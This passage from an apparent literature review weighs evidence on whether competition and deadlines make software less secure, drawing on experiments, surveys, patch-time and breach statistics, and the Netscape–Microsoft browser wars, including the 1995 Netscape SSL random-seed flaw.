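| Not asked, €200 | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Overall, 62% of the freelancers who were asked for security delivered a secure solution, compared with 19% of those who were not. Doubling the pay was associated with a smaller rise, from 30% to 50%, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Being asked therefore seems to matter at least as much as money. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, 12 of the 20 students who were asked for security provided some, and none of the 20 others did.

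Pay also affected who took the job, which complicates the result for pay. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted it at 100 euros and 14 of 20 at 200. Those who thought secure work deserved more money may have declined, in which case comparing only those who accepted would miss part of the effect of pay.

Asking for security did not guarantee good security either. Five of the 13 secure solutions from the groups that were asked used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt, and scored 1 on a scale that goes up to 7. Other freelancers used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different alphabet and can be reversed by anyone, and more time would not correct that misunderstanding.

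The researchers set no deadline, although one freelancer gave lack of time as a reason for putting functionality first. The freelancers took 3.2 days on average to deliver. When the supposed start-up then asked those with insecure solutions to add protection, half of them did so in about three hours or less. Skipping one such protection would save too little time to decide a product race, but a large product needs many of them. A race could also reduce security if it leads managers to ask for features and never mention security, even when the schedule leaves time for both.

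Rewards can have a similar effect to requests. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 84 students in 14 teams on a software engineering course. Some teams could earn bonus points by reducing the number of problems that automatic security scanners found per line of code, and a larger proportional reduction between two rounds of work earned a larger bonus. The other teams had the same grading scheme without the link to security scans. The rewarded teams had significantly fewer problems per line, and they didn't achieve this by padding their programs with extra code. But the researchers measured the outcome with the same scanner results that determined the bonus, and a problem found by a scanner isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker could use.

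Another recent experiment varied only how urgent the work appeared. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 students who reviewed six patches to a charting program, some labelled high priority and some low. Although the researchers controlled for quality, the students put more visual effort into the high-priority patches and rated them as better. The label did not affect which patches they accepted. The students worked at their own pace and nobody measured security, so the experiment shows how apparent urgency can affect a reviewer's judgement but provides little evidence about haste. The paper's methods section also opens by describing what appears to be a different study, about AI assistants, which is a reason for caution about the details.

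None of these three experiments tested security under a real shortage of time. The argument that deadlines cause vulnerabilities therefore depends on combining two findings, that hurried people make more mistakes overall and that developers neglect security when nobody asks for it.

### What developers report

Surveys reach working professionals, but they record what people believe about their work. *Think secure from the beginning* (Assal and Chiasson, 2019) surveyed 123 developers in Canada and the United States. Most cared about security and generally disagreed with statements in favour of ignoring or postponing it. Still, 24% reported that their team had shipped vulnerable code, and 11% reported a breach. Assal and Chiasson blame a lack of organisational support more than individual carelessness. Their results did not differ significantly between development methods, such as traditional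 step-by-step planning and the shorter cycles of agile development, which is some evidence against the view that short cycles are themselves the problem.

In *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) report that the strongest deterrents in that survey were the belief that security was irrelevant to the product and a combination of competing priorities and no plan. Deadlines could well be among the competing priorities, but more time wouldn't necessarily change the belief that security is irrelevant.

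Ryan and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 1,048 people who code frequently, of whom 962 passed the screening tests. They asked whether each workplace carried out 12 common security activities, such as hiring outside specialists to attack the software. Among respondents whose workplaces did all 12, 91% thought their team gave security a lot or a great deal of priority. Yet 59% of that group spent about two hours a week or less on it. This could be a sign of neglect, although Ryan and colleagues point out that in some places security may be so much a part of daily work that nobody counts the hours. One respondent complained that their team recorded bugs correctly but had too little time to check whether the fixes worked.

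Workplaces that set aside time for security, supported it and talked about it also tended to carry out more of the 12 activities. This is a correlation, and it may arise because well-run companies do all of these things. The respondents were volunteers whom the researchers reached largely through well-known programmers' online followings, and the survey closed in January 2022, before AI tools changed how many developers write code. Surveys that security vendors pay for are even weaker evidence because the sponsor sells security products, so they can't settle a research question, though they may help researchers find one.

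### From a deadline to a race

Competition may not be the main source of deadlines. Kuutila and colleagues concluded that time pressure usually comes from mistakes in estimating how much work a project needs. They also describe workplaces that treat long hours as proof of commitment, and managers who create a sense of emergency. All of these problems could also occur at a company with no competitors.

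One case in their review comes closer to a race. Researchers followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students into a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. Its managers believed they had to make ever faster decisions to survive in their market. This helped the company grow at first, but later the managers ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed over the quality of their decisions. The case shows how belief in a race can damage judgement, though it concerns business decisions and not software vulnerabilities.

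Laboratory deadlines also differ from market races. A student in an experiment can't postpone a feature, hire more testers or issue a patch next month, as a firm can, so experiments may exaggerate the harm. But they may also understate it, because a session lasts an hour or two, while a race can go on for years and lead to exhaustion and burnout.

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of the bank JPMorgan Chase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He wrote that fierce competition had led the bank's software suppliers to put new features ahead of security, and that this often resulted in rushed releases without adequate protection. Over the previous three years, incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to cut off some of them and spend heavily on limiting the damage.

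Opet sees the consequences of suppliers' failures at first hand and is well placed to judge them, but the letter names no supplier and doesn't trace any incident to a rushed release. Customers can tell that a product was insecure more easily than they can tell why, and JPMorgan Chase has an interest in persuading suppliers to spend more on protection. Opet also complains that customers have little choice but to rely on a small set of leading providers. A few large firms can still race each other, but if customers can't easily leave a careless supplier, too little competition may also be part of the problem.

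## Statistical studies of competition and security

In his letter, Opet blames competition for insecure software, but one bank can observe only its own suppliers. Economists can compare many firms and check whether those with more rivals have better or worse security. Few have done this, and none of their studies records whether a firm rushed its product to market. Most measure security by patch time or data breaches, because outsiders can date and count patches and breaches.

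### Vendors with the same flaw

Several companies often have to fix the same flaw because their products contain the same code, as happened with Log4Shell. The number of vendors affected varies by flaw. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) used this variation in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* to estimate the effect of competition on how long vendors take to release a patch. Two of them also co-wrote *Sell First, Fix Later*.

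They separated two effects. The first comes from competition. Customers can compare vendors that sell similar products and punish the slowest, so each vendor has a reason to keep up with its rivals. This effect brought patches forward by 52 days on average. The second comes from the danger that another vendor will patch first, because a published patch gives attackers clues about the flaw that they can use against vendors still working on their own repairs. A company in an unrelated market can also create this danger. This second effect brought patches forward by about 24 days.

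*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the study, again found evidence for a direct effect of rivals and an indirect effect of vendors in other markets. According to Jo, its data cover a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003.

An effect of 52 days is large, but competition may not account for all of it. When many vendors share a flaw, the first to fix it can show the others how, so their patches take less work. A widely shared flaw may also get more attention from the press and large customers. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors were quicker to patch flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that put a system out of action. If the flaws that rivals share tend to be more alarming, vendors would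 patch them quickly even without fear of losing customers.

The 2005 version also found that a vendor with 10% higher sales of the affected product released its patch about 2.5 days earlier. This fits the argument in *Sell First, Fix Later* that a patch costs about the same however many copies it repairs. If the relationship holds for larger differences, a vendor with twice the sales would be about 18 days faster. Market concentration could therefore both slow patching, because firms have fewer rivals, and speed it up, because each firm has more customers. A study that looks only at concentration measures the combined effect.

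### Browser makers with fewer rivals

Jo's model of browser competition predicts less security per firm as the number of rivals grows beyond two, and Jo found support for this in data on real patches. The 2017 version of the study covers 586 cases from 2007 to 2016, each pairing a vulnerability with the browser it affected. The cases came from three programmes that find or buy vulnerabilities and report them to vendors. The programmes record when they notify the vendor, so Jo could measure the time from notification to patch, which averaged 100 days.

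Jo counted a browser as a competitor if it had more than 0.5% of the market, which gave between four and eight competitors at any one time. Jo controlled for the severity and type of each flaw, the age of the software, the vendor and the date. With one fewer competitor, patches came about five and a half days sooner, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to ten days, based on the standard error. A 1,000-point rise in the HHI, a measure of market concentration, was associated with patches coming about eight and a half days sooner.

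Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of Jo's cases, or about three quarters, although it had only 29% of the browser vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database for those years. Chrome had 30% of those vulnerabilities but accounts for just 32 cases. The result therefore mainly reflects how quickly Microsoft repaired Internet Explorer.

That makes timing a serious problem. Concentration tended to rise over the decade, and patches also became faster, by about 1.5 days each quarter, or some 59 days over the whole period. Jo subtracted this steady trend, but companies rarely improve steadily. If Microsoft reorganised its patching in a few years when the market also happened to be concentrated, the improvement would appear in the regression as an effect of concentration. Because every browser faces the same market in a given quarter, the 586 cases contain at most 40 different concentration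 values, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the one above.

Jo also controlled for whether a flaw became public within the programme's deadline, and this adjustment could distort the estimate. Disclosure within the deadline was associated with patches arriving about 49 days sooner. But the programmes normally publish a flaw once a patch exists, so a quick patch can itself cause early disclosure.

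Jo also concluded that having fewer rivals speeds up patching less for a dominant browser. One regression suggests that the effect even reverses, with the loss of a competitor shortening patch time by about 9% for most browsers but lengthening it by about 59% for a browser with at least half the market. However, an ordinary linear regression on the same data found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, and only about 50 cases involve a browser that large. Jo's finding about dominance is therefore less reliable than the main result.

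The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses patches from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same two conclusions. Eight of its ten years overlap with the earlier version, so it shows that the conclusions hold when the dates change but doesn't independently confirm them.

### A browser maker adopts its rival's code

In December 2018 Microsoft unexpectedly announced that it would rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium, the Google-led open-source project that Chrome is built on. This meant giving up its own rendering engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the user sees. In *Open at the Core*, Haese and Peukert (2025) treated the switch as a natural experiment and compared what happened to Edge and Chrome with what happened to Firefox and Safari.

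After the new Edge appeared in January 2020, the number of people reporting vulnerabilities in it nearly quadrupled relative to Firefox and Safari. On the same comparison, the number of vulnerabilities fixed rose by 421% at Microsoft and 239% at Google. These percentages exaggerate the change at the two companies because fixes in Firefox and Safari fell by about half, although that fall was not statistically significant. By the study's estimates, Microsoft's fixes rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level and Google's to about 1.7 times.

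The number of fixes could have risen because more people were looking for flaws or because the software had more of them. Haese and Peukert consider closer scrutiny the more likely explanation, and the number of people reviewing Chromium's code grew. But Microsoft had also started paying for reports of flaws in the new Edge in August 2019, which could explain much of the increase in reporting. Edge and Chrome also now shared most of their code, so the same flaw could appear in both companies' lists.

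The average time between major versions of Edge fell from 203 days to 53 just as Microsoft stopped competing with Google over the browser engine. The two companies still competed for users, and Edge gained market share, mostly from less popular browsers. This is some evidence that rivals can share security work and still compete, but Haese and Peukert did not measure whether attackers succeeded less often.

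### What patch time leaves out

Neither Arora and colleagues nor Jo measured how many vulnerabilities a vendor shipped, so their results cannot show whether competition made products more or less secure at release. A small difference in the number of flaws can outweigh a small difference in patch time. Suppose a browser maker receives reports of 100 vulnerabilities and takes 100 days to fix each one, which exposes its users to 10,000 "flaw-days" of waiting for patches. If one competitor leaves the market and patch time falls to 95 days, as in Jo's estimate, the total falls to 9,500. But if the browser maker also ships 106 vulnerabilities instead of 100, the total rises to 10,070, slightly more than before the competitor left.

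Jo also included only vulnerabilities that vendors eventually patched, so a vendor that never fixed its hardest cases would look faster than one that fixed them after a year. Patch times also leave out the delay before users install the fix. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that many organisations keep running old web server software long after a secure version exists.

Patch studies can still test the part of the belief that concerns a product's later life, and on that they disagree.

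### Hospitals and visible quality

Data breaches are closer to the harm people care about than patch times are, and American hospitals have to report them. Hospitals also compete within fairly clear geographical areas, which makes concentration easier to measure than in software. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, studied about 200 hospital breaches between 2006 and August 2011. They measured concentration in each of about 380 urban areas with an HHI based on hospital beds. They controlled for each area's total beds, population and average income, and for how long its state had required organisations to disclose breaches.

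A 100-point rise in the HHI went with about 5% fewer breaches. Because the effect compounds, the difference between five equal hospitals (an HHI of 2,000) and four (2,500) is

0.949⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or about 23% fewer breaches in the more concentrated area. Telang had also worked on the patch study by Arora and colleagues, in which competition appeared to help.

Gaynor and colleagues suggest that competition gives hospitals a reason to shift spending from data protection to services patients can see. A patient choosing between hospitals can notice a new building or a famous medical school, but can't check how well each hospital protects patient records. To support this explanation, they found that hospitals in more competitive areas were more likely to train doctors and to have links with a medical school. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove their explanation. Teaching hospitals may also cluster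 in large cities for historical reasons.

Part of the main result may simply reflect the number of hospitals in each area, which the analysis did not adjust for. If every hospital ran the same risk of a breach, an area with four hospitals would have 20% fewer breaches than one with five, even if competition had no effect on behaviour. Larger hospitals did run a higher risk, which would offset part of this difference.

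Comparing individual hospitals avoids the problem but gives weaker evidence. Across 4,040 hospitals, a 100-point rise in the HHI was associated with 1.8% lower odds of a breach. Once the researchers allowed for differences between areas and hospitals, the estimated reductions ranged from 0.7% to 1.6% and were no longer statistically significant.

Gaynor and colleagues also don't say how many of the breaches involved software. Their opening example is a breach at Stanford Hospital, where a contractor's actions left the records of 20,000 patients online for almost a year, so an attacker would not have needed a software vulnerability to get them. Later studies with better records suggest that such cases were typical. Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, notes that many healthcare breaches were mistakes, such as lost papers. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*,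 used federal reports from 2010 to 2022 and found that hospitals not yet involved in a merger had a 2.7% chance of a breach through insider misconduct over two years, compared with 0.52% for hacking. By those figures, hackers caused about one breach in six, and some of them may have used stolen passwords rather than software flaws.

The hospital result is therefore better evidence of how competition affects how carefully organizations handle confidential data than of how it affects code. The explanation could also apply to software companies, because their customers can't see most security work either. But hospitals buy most of their software, and the firm that wrote the flawed program may face quite different competition.

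### Mergers and shared suppliers

Clement found that hospital breaches became more common around mergers, whereas mergers might be expected to reduce breaches if competition makes hospitals careless. The study compared hospitals in the period from one year before their merger closed to one year after it with hospitals that were still at least two years away from merging.

| Chance of a breach | Merger still years away | Around a merger |
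|---|---|---|
| Any breach, two years | about 3% | about 6% |
| Insider misconduct, two years | 2.7% | about 3.5% |
| Hacking, two years | 0.52% | 2.6% |
| Hacking, year before closing | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Hacking, year after closing | 0.38% | 1.19% |

The rise in misconduct was not statistically significant, so hacking accounts for most of the increase. According to Clement, hacking rises because criminals learn from merger news which hospitals may be worth attacking, and because joining two incompatible computer systems creates new weaknesses. Part of the increase may come from better detection, if buyers inspect a hospital's systems before completing the deal.

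The timing is evidence against blaming weaker competition, because hacking had already risen tenfold in the year before the deal closed, when the two hospitals were still separate businesses. Clement's study shows that moving to a more concentrated market can itself be dangerous. It doesn't contradict the study by Gaynor and colleagues, which compared areas with different levels of concentration over several years.

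Marti studied hospital software suppliers by matching breach reports with a database of the technology each hospital used. Hospitals followed the organisations that negotiate purchases for many hospitals, or copied the largest hospitals nearby, and did not appear to choose their systems for security. They reacted little when someone exposed a vulnerability in a product. After a breach they tended to buy extra security tools but keep the same supplier of electronic health records. A supplier that improves its security can't expect to win many such buyers, however many competitors it has.

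Hospitals with vulnerable products did have more breaches, though, and so did hospitals that shared a supplier with other large healthcare providers. Marti attributes this to criminals gaining more from an attack they can repeat on many targets. De Cornière and Taylor similarly assume that hackers prefer large firms. Concentration among software suppliers could then increase the damage from each flaw, even if the leading supplier wrote better code and patched it faster. Marti concludes that competition authorities could help protect patients' data. The finding supports having more suppliers, but it is not evidence that those suppliers would be more careful.

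### Firms in other industries

Two recent studies cover a broader range of firms. *The Impact of Competitive Threats from the Product Market on Data Breaches* (Cao, Cheng and Liao, 2023) examined breaches from 2005 to 2018 and found that firms facing stronger competitive threats were more likely to suffer a breach. Firms with a chief information or technology officer were also more likely to suffer one. Hiring such an officer probably doesn't cause breaches, but firms that have one may hold more data or be better at noticing intrusions. The same could be true of firms in highly competitive markets.

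Avramidis, Panagopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Customer data privacy & security as a firm strategy*, found that firms responded to stronger competition by making more use of privacy and security to set themselves apart from rivals. They tried to rule out that a firm's privacy choices had changed the competition it faced by predicting that competition from broad shifts outside the firm's control and the firm's exposure to them. The strategy could reduce revenue, but it also lowered the risk of lawsuits.

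Both findings can be true. A firm under competitive pressure may promote its security and still suffer more breaches, either because its promises are shallow or because it is a more attractive target. Avramidis and colleagues measured firms' security efforts, and Cao and colleagues measured breaches. Neither study isolates flaws in the software the firms sold.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they define rivals differently. Arora and colleagues counted vendors with a similar product and the same flaw to fix. Jo counted every browser above 0.5% of the market, so losing a tiny browser changed the number of competitors as much as losing Firefox would have. A large browser maker has little reason to change its patching when a competitor with 1% of users disappears. Competition between neighbouring hospitals for patients does not measure how many software companies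 compete for the hospitals' business.

Customers' ability to judge security probably matters more. When vendors share a flaw, customers can see unusually clearly which of them have fixed it. Patients have no similar way to compare hospitals, and Marti cites earlier research in which a breach had no immediate effect on patients' choice of hospital. Competition was associated with better security among the software vendors and worse security among the hospitals, as one would expect if firms compete on what customers can see.

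Browsers fit this pattern less well. Users can find out which browser had an unpatched flaw, though few are likely to check, and Jo's data don't measure what users knew. Extra rivals may weaken the reward for better security, as Jo's model proposes, but the changes in Microsoft's patching over the decade could produce the same figures.

Differences in how firms earn their money don't explain the conflicting findings either. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, competition is more likely to improve security when firms earn their money from advertising than when they charge a price. The patch studies suggest the opposite. Under competition, vendors that mostly sold their products patched faster, while free browsers were patched more slowly. But Jo's browser data are a poor test of the prediction about advertising, because three quarters of the cases come from Internet Explorer, which Microsoft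 supported with revenue from its other products.

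## The browser wars in the documentary record

Netscape and Microsoft competed for the browser market from 1995 to about 1998, in the best-known product race in software. The patch data that Arora and colleagues analysed begin in 2000, and Jo's begin in 2007, so neither dataset covers that race. Microsoft won and had almost no competition until Firefox and then Chrome took users from Internet Explorer. In 2025 a new race began over browsers that an AI system can operate.

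Over thirty years, browsers have been through a race, a near-monopoly, renewed competition and a second race. Much else changed in that time, including the tools for finding flaws and the amount of money people handle online, so a comparison of these periods is weaker evidence than a natural experiment. But emails, court findings and participants' accounts sometimes show why a company made a decision, which patch times can't.

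### Netscape against Microsoft

Hoffmann recounts in *Browser Wars* that in April 1994 Netscape's founders hired five of the programmers behind Mosaic, a popular early browser, and told them to beat Mosaic. Microsoft licensed Mosaic's code to get its own browser out quickly.

| Year | Netscape | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Navigator 1.0 (December) | none |
| 1995 | Navigator 1.1 and 1.2 | Internet Explorer 1.0 (August), 2.0 (November) |
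| 1996 | Navigator 2.0 (March), 3.0 (August) | Internet Explorer 3.0 (August) |
| 1997 | Communicator 4.0 (June) | Internet Explorer 4.0 (September) |

The Dr. Dobb's article *Browser Wars* calls Internet Explorer 2.0 hasty, but the release also added support for the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts data sent between a browser and a website. Netscape had developed SSL so that people could safely send card numbers, and Microsoft had to match it.

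### Netscape's predictable keys

SSL scrambles data with a secret key, a large number that an eavesdropper should be able to find only by trying every possibility. Netscape's American edition used 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. US export rules limited the international edition to 40 secret bits, or about a trillion keys, a weakness Netscape could not have fixed by taking more time. In August 1995 a French student used 120 workstations and two supercomputers to find one of these keys in eight days.

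The flaw that two Berkeley graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, announced on 17 September 1995 was Netscape's own, and it affected both editions. A computer can't calculate truly random numbers, so the browser started from a "seed" and scrambled it into numbers that looked random. Goldberg and Wagner, in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, explain that the Unix version made its seed from the time of day and two process IDs, which are the numbers that the operating system gives to a running program and to the program that started it (its parent):

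a = f(microseconds)

b = f(process ID + seconds + 4096 × parent's process ID)

seed = MD5(a, b)

Here *f* is a fixed formula and MD5 is a published hash function, so anyone who knew the time and the two IDs could compute the seed. The browser hashed the seed to get one number, then added 1 to the seed and hashed it again to get the next. It sent one of these numbers, called the challenge, to the website unencrypted and used the next number as the secret key.

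The challenge let an eavesdropper check guesses. Someone with an account on the same machine could look up both process IDs with a standard command, and could learn the time to the nearest second by recording network traffic. That left only the microseconds to guess, which had a million possible values. For each value, the attacker computed the challenge and compared it with the real one. When they matched, the next number was the key. An ordinary workstation could test all million values in about 25 seconds.

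An outsider had more to guess, with at most 27 unknown bits in the process IDs and 20 in the microseconds. Those 47 bits allow about 140 trillion seeds, and at the same speed, one workstation would need about a century to try them all. But the parent's ID was often 1, which cuts the search to nine and a half days. An attacker could also narrow down the browser's ID by sending an email that was bound to bounce, because the mail program put its own recent process ID in the reply. If that left 100 candidates, the search would take about 40 minutes. Goldberg's announcement, *Netscape SSL implementation cracked!* (1995), adds that the browser did not appear to choose a new seed for later connections, so breaking the first made the rest easy.

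People disagreed about how many users were in serious danger. Jeff Weinstein, who had taken over Netscape's security library, wrote in *Re: netscape's response* (1995) that the Unix version was the most vulnerable and that less than 10% of users ran it. Goldberg and Wagner thought the Windows and Macintosh versions were easier to attack because their seeds were even less random. Netscape reported no thefts.

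### Did Netscape ignore a warning?

Later accounts say that Phillip Hallam-Baker, then a researcher at the physics laboratory CERN, reported the problem to Netscape in 1994, before the browser came out. The evidence from the time is weaker. In a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, Hallam-Baker (1996) says that a Netscape engineer had disconnected a test meant to detect poor random numbers, but he does not mention having warned the company.

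There is better evidence that Netscape turned down a security review. Jim Bidzos, president of the encryption company RSA Data Security, told the Wall Street Journal that his firm had offered to examine Netscape's security when the browser was first introduced and that Netscape had declined (Sandberg, 1995, *Netscape's Internet Software Contains Flaw That Jeopardizes Security of Data*). But an offer to look for flaws is not a warning about a particular one. General advice was also available. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in New Zealand, points out in *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems* (1996) that there was already a literature on random numbers for encryption, including an article with ready-to-use code. That article appeared in November 1994, a month before Navigator 1.0.

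A more specific clue appeared on 29 August, 19 days before the break, when Goldberg (1995) posted *Netscape's RNG*, an analysis of the browser's random number routine. Netscape said it learned of the problem only from the September announcement. On this evidence, Netscape missed several chances to find the flaw but probably didn't knowingly ship the browser with it.

More time also would probably not have been enough. The programmer Eric Young (1995), in *Re: NYT on Netscape Crack*, pointed out that ordinary tests can't catch a bad seed because the resulting numbers still look random. Someone who knows what to look for has to read the code. Another participant in the discussion thought Netscape's programmers knew little about cryptography. Weinstein, who had not been there when the code was written, could not say how the mistake arose.

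Competition from Microsoft can't have caused the flaw, because Netscape had been distributing the affected software for months before Internet Explorer existed. Netscape was racing Mosaic at the time, and this may have made the delay of an outside review seem unacceptable, but neither Bidzos nor Netscape gave that as the reason for refusing the review.

### Repairs and rival protocols

Netscape repaired the flaw quickly. On 19 September it promised in a press release, *Potential Vulnerability in Netscape Products* (1995), to raise the amount of unpredictable information in the seed from about 30 bits to about 300. Six days later its chief scientist, Taher Elgamal, published the new code in *Random seed* (1995) and asked outsiders to comment within 24 hours. Test versions of the repaired browser were due on 27 September, ten days after the flaw was announced, according to the release Weinstein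 (1995) posted as *Security Update news release*. By October the company was also offering a "bug bounty". In the exchange *Re: Netscape rewards are an insult* (1995), Wagner called the bounty an improvement.

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora and colleagues predict a pattern close to this one, in which a company releases flawed software early and then invests heavily in patches. Gutmann reports that the code added in the quick repair failed to close some files on Windows, so a server that ran long enough could no longer collect random data properly, and its keys became weaker without any visible error.

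Netscape had strong reasons to act, since its plans depended on people trusting online shopping. However, *Security Flaw Is Discovered In Software Used in Shopping* (Markoff, 1995) reported that its shares fell only 75 cents, to $52.50, on the day the news began to spread, though few people outside specialist circles had heard of the flaw by then. Netscape had roughly 75% of the market, so worried users had few alternatives.

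Rivalry between Netscape and Microsoft improved SSL and gave users better encryption. According to Gutmann, someone broke the first version within ten minutes of its unveiling, and the second version had weaknesses too. Hallam-Baker describes a program that could send a user to the wrong website while the browser still showed that the connection was secure. Microsoft wanted to avoid depending on its rival's protocol, and in October 1995 it answered with a competing one, PCT, which fixed a number of the holes. Hallam-Baker thinks Microsoft's aim was to force Netscape to make SSL an open standard. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The SSL 3.0 Protocol* says that later work included PCT's advances. A standards body eventually took over the design as TLS, whose successors still protect web traffic.

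### Java and ActiveX

Both companies also wanted web pages to run programs. Netscape adopted Sun Microsystems' Java language, and Navigator 2.0 ran small Java programs called applets. Microsoft promoted ActiveX controls, Windows components that the browser can install when a web page requires them.

Java's designers expected hostile programs. *HotJava: The Security Story*, the security document for Sun's browser, calls importing code over a network "an open invitation to security problems" and describes several layers of defence. Together these layers formed a sandbox, a restricted environment in which an applet could draw on the screen but not, for example, read the user's files.

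Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found a significant number of flaws in the Java sandbox in Sun's and Netscape's browsers. Some were programming errors. Others came from features that interacted in unexpected ways, or from differences between the Java language and bytecode, the lower-level form in which applets travel. Bytecode could do things the language forbade, so checking the language's rules was not enough. The worst flaws Gutmann describes let an applet run any code on the computer as soon as someone opened a page. A January 1997 version of this Princeton study, *Java Security: Web Browsers and Beyond*, added Internet Explorer and again attributed the flaws to the design of the language and bytecode as well as to coding errors. More testing before release would probably have caught some of the coding errors, but the design problems were harder to remove.

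ActiveX had no sandbox, so a control ran as an ordinary Windows program with the user's full permissions. The main protection was a digital signature. According to eWeek's *The Lame Blame of ActiveX*, which defends the technology, the signature proves who wrote a control, not that it is safe. The browser asked users before installing a control. On the Bugtraq mailing list, Andreas Bogk (1997), in *Re: Active X exploit*, wrote that there was simply no security. Another participant replied that signed code was more secure than shop-bought software, because a user who trusted the signer at least knew nobody had tampered with the code since it was signed.

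Trusting the signer can still go wrong if the signer is honest but careless. A hostile web page may be able to call a reputable company's control and exploit a vulnerability in it. ActiveX was notorious for this by 2003, although FitzGerald (2003), in *Re: RIP: ActiveX controls in Internet Explorer?*, argued that add-ons for other browsers were dangerous too, because many of their developers understood little about security.

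ActiveX and Java came out of the same race, so competition alone can't explain the difference between their designs. Microsoft's position explains more of it. ActiveX let Microsoft answer Java quickly by reusing components that Windows programmers already knew, and it gave websites a reason to depend on Windows. Java programs were supposed to run on any system, which suited Microsoft's rivals.

### Evidence that speed drove these choices

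The fullest evidence on how the companies worked comes from *Competing on Internet Time* (Cusumano and Yoffie, 1998), which draws on interviews with more than 40 managers and engineers at Netscape and Microsoft in 1997 and 1998. Netscape's managers described adding features late because a rival's move had made them urgent. Three quarters of the way through work on Communicator 4.0, they added Netcaster, which delivered web content automatically, to pre-empt a similar Microsoft feature. Netcaster had never been in the specification, and it worked poorly at first.

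Late features received much less testing than early ones. Netscape had no set policy on code reviews and fewer testers than Microsoft. Microsoft was in the same race, but the manager of its early browser projects said his teams reviewed every addition to the code. Money probably explains some of the difference, since he also said the projects had no budget limit. Fast releases can also improve quality. Research summarised by MIT Sloan Management Review, which covered Internet Explorer 3.0 among other projects, found that giving customers an early version with few functions improved quality dramatically.

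The interviews are good evidence of haste, but they are weak evidence about vulnerabilities because they concern quality in general and took place after Netscape had replaced the team responsible for the faulty keys.

The antitrust case against Microsoft documents a decision that was made for competitive reasons, though not in haste, and that harmed security. In December 1996 the Microsoft executive James Allchin wrote to his boss that he didn't see how Internet Explorer could win by chasing Netscape's features and that Microsoft had to "leverage Windows more", according to Hoffmann. Microsoft then built the browser deeply into the operating system. The judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found in 1999 that the company had mixed browser and Windows code more than any consumer benefit required. In findings reprinted by CIOL, he wrote that this had "unjustifiably jeopardized the stability and security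 of the operating system", partly because it helped viruses that arrived through the browser.

In findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge wrote that some corporate customers preferred to use one browser on every operating system, partly to apply consistent security and privacy policies. The judge also wrote that Internet Explorer's rapid improvement gave Netscape an incentive to improve its product, a passage Microsoft quoted in its own defence.

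None of this evidence gives a vulnerability rate for the 1990s comparable with those for later periods. The CVE catalogue began only in 1999, and Microsoft started numbering its security bulletins in 1998. Before then, people learned of flaws from mailing lists, newspapers and the companies' own announcements, and nobody knows how many the companies fixed silently. Outsiders also could not read the source code, so Goldberg and Wagner had to reconstruct Netscape's routine from the finished program. A count of the known flaws would mostly reflect how many students and hobbyists were looking for them.

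### Internet Explorer 6 without rivals

Microsoft had released four major versions of its browser in just over two years, but after releasing Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001, it did not release the next version until October 2006. In between, the browser's market share rose above 90%, and in 2003 Microsoft said it would stop making separate new versions for Windows and would deliver improvements with the next edition of the operating system.

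In June 2004 criminals broke into websites that ran Microsoft's server software and planted code that attacked visitors using Internet Explorer. The code installed a program that recorded what they typed, including passwords. The attack relied partly on an ActiveX component that could write files to the user's disk, a weakness a researcher had published about ten months earlier. Microsoft disabled the component in early July. The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, suggested switching to another browser, among other precautions.

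The security company ScanIT counted the days in 2004 on which a browser had a publicly known flaw that attackers could exploit remotely and for which no patch existed. The security specialist Bruce Schneier published the results on his blog in 2005:

| Browser | Days at risk in 2004 | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 359 | 98% |
| Opera | 65 | 17% |
| Firefox | 56 | 15% |

Researchers' focus on Internet Explorer could explain part of the gap, but Microsoft also had far more money to fix flaws than the makers of Firefox or Opera.

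This period provides the strongest objection to blaming races for insecure software. The usual reply is that Internet Explorer 6 inherited its flaws from an earlier race. Microsoft introduced ActiveX and tied the browser closely to Windows while competing with Netscape. By 2001 many companies had built internal websites that depended on these features, so Microsoft could not remove them without breaking its customers' systems. The 2004 attack fits this explanation, since it used an ActiveX component.

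The inherited design explains why the weaknesses existed, but not why Microsoft left a published one unfixed for ten months or went five years without releasing a new version. A company that feared losing users would have had more reason to hurry. Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the record. The race helped produce a dangerous design, and the lack of rivals meant Microsoft risked little by leaving it in place.

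Microsoft did make one large improvement before it faced a serious competitor. In August 2004, a free update to Windows XP blocked unrequested ActiveX installations and limited what an attacker could do after getting past the browser's first defences. The update followed the company's 2002 security programme and preceded Firefox 1.0, which was released that November. But Microsoft did not reverse its plans and announce a new browser for existing Windows users until February 2005, three months after Firefox's release.

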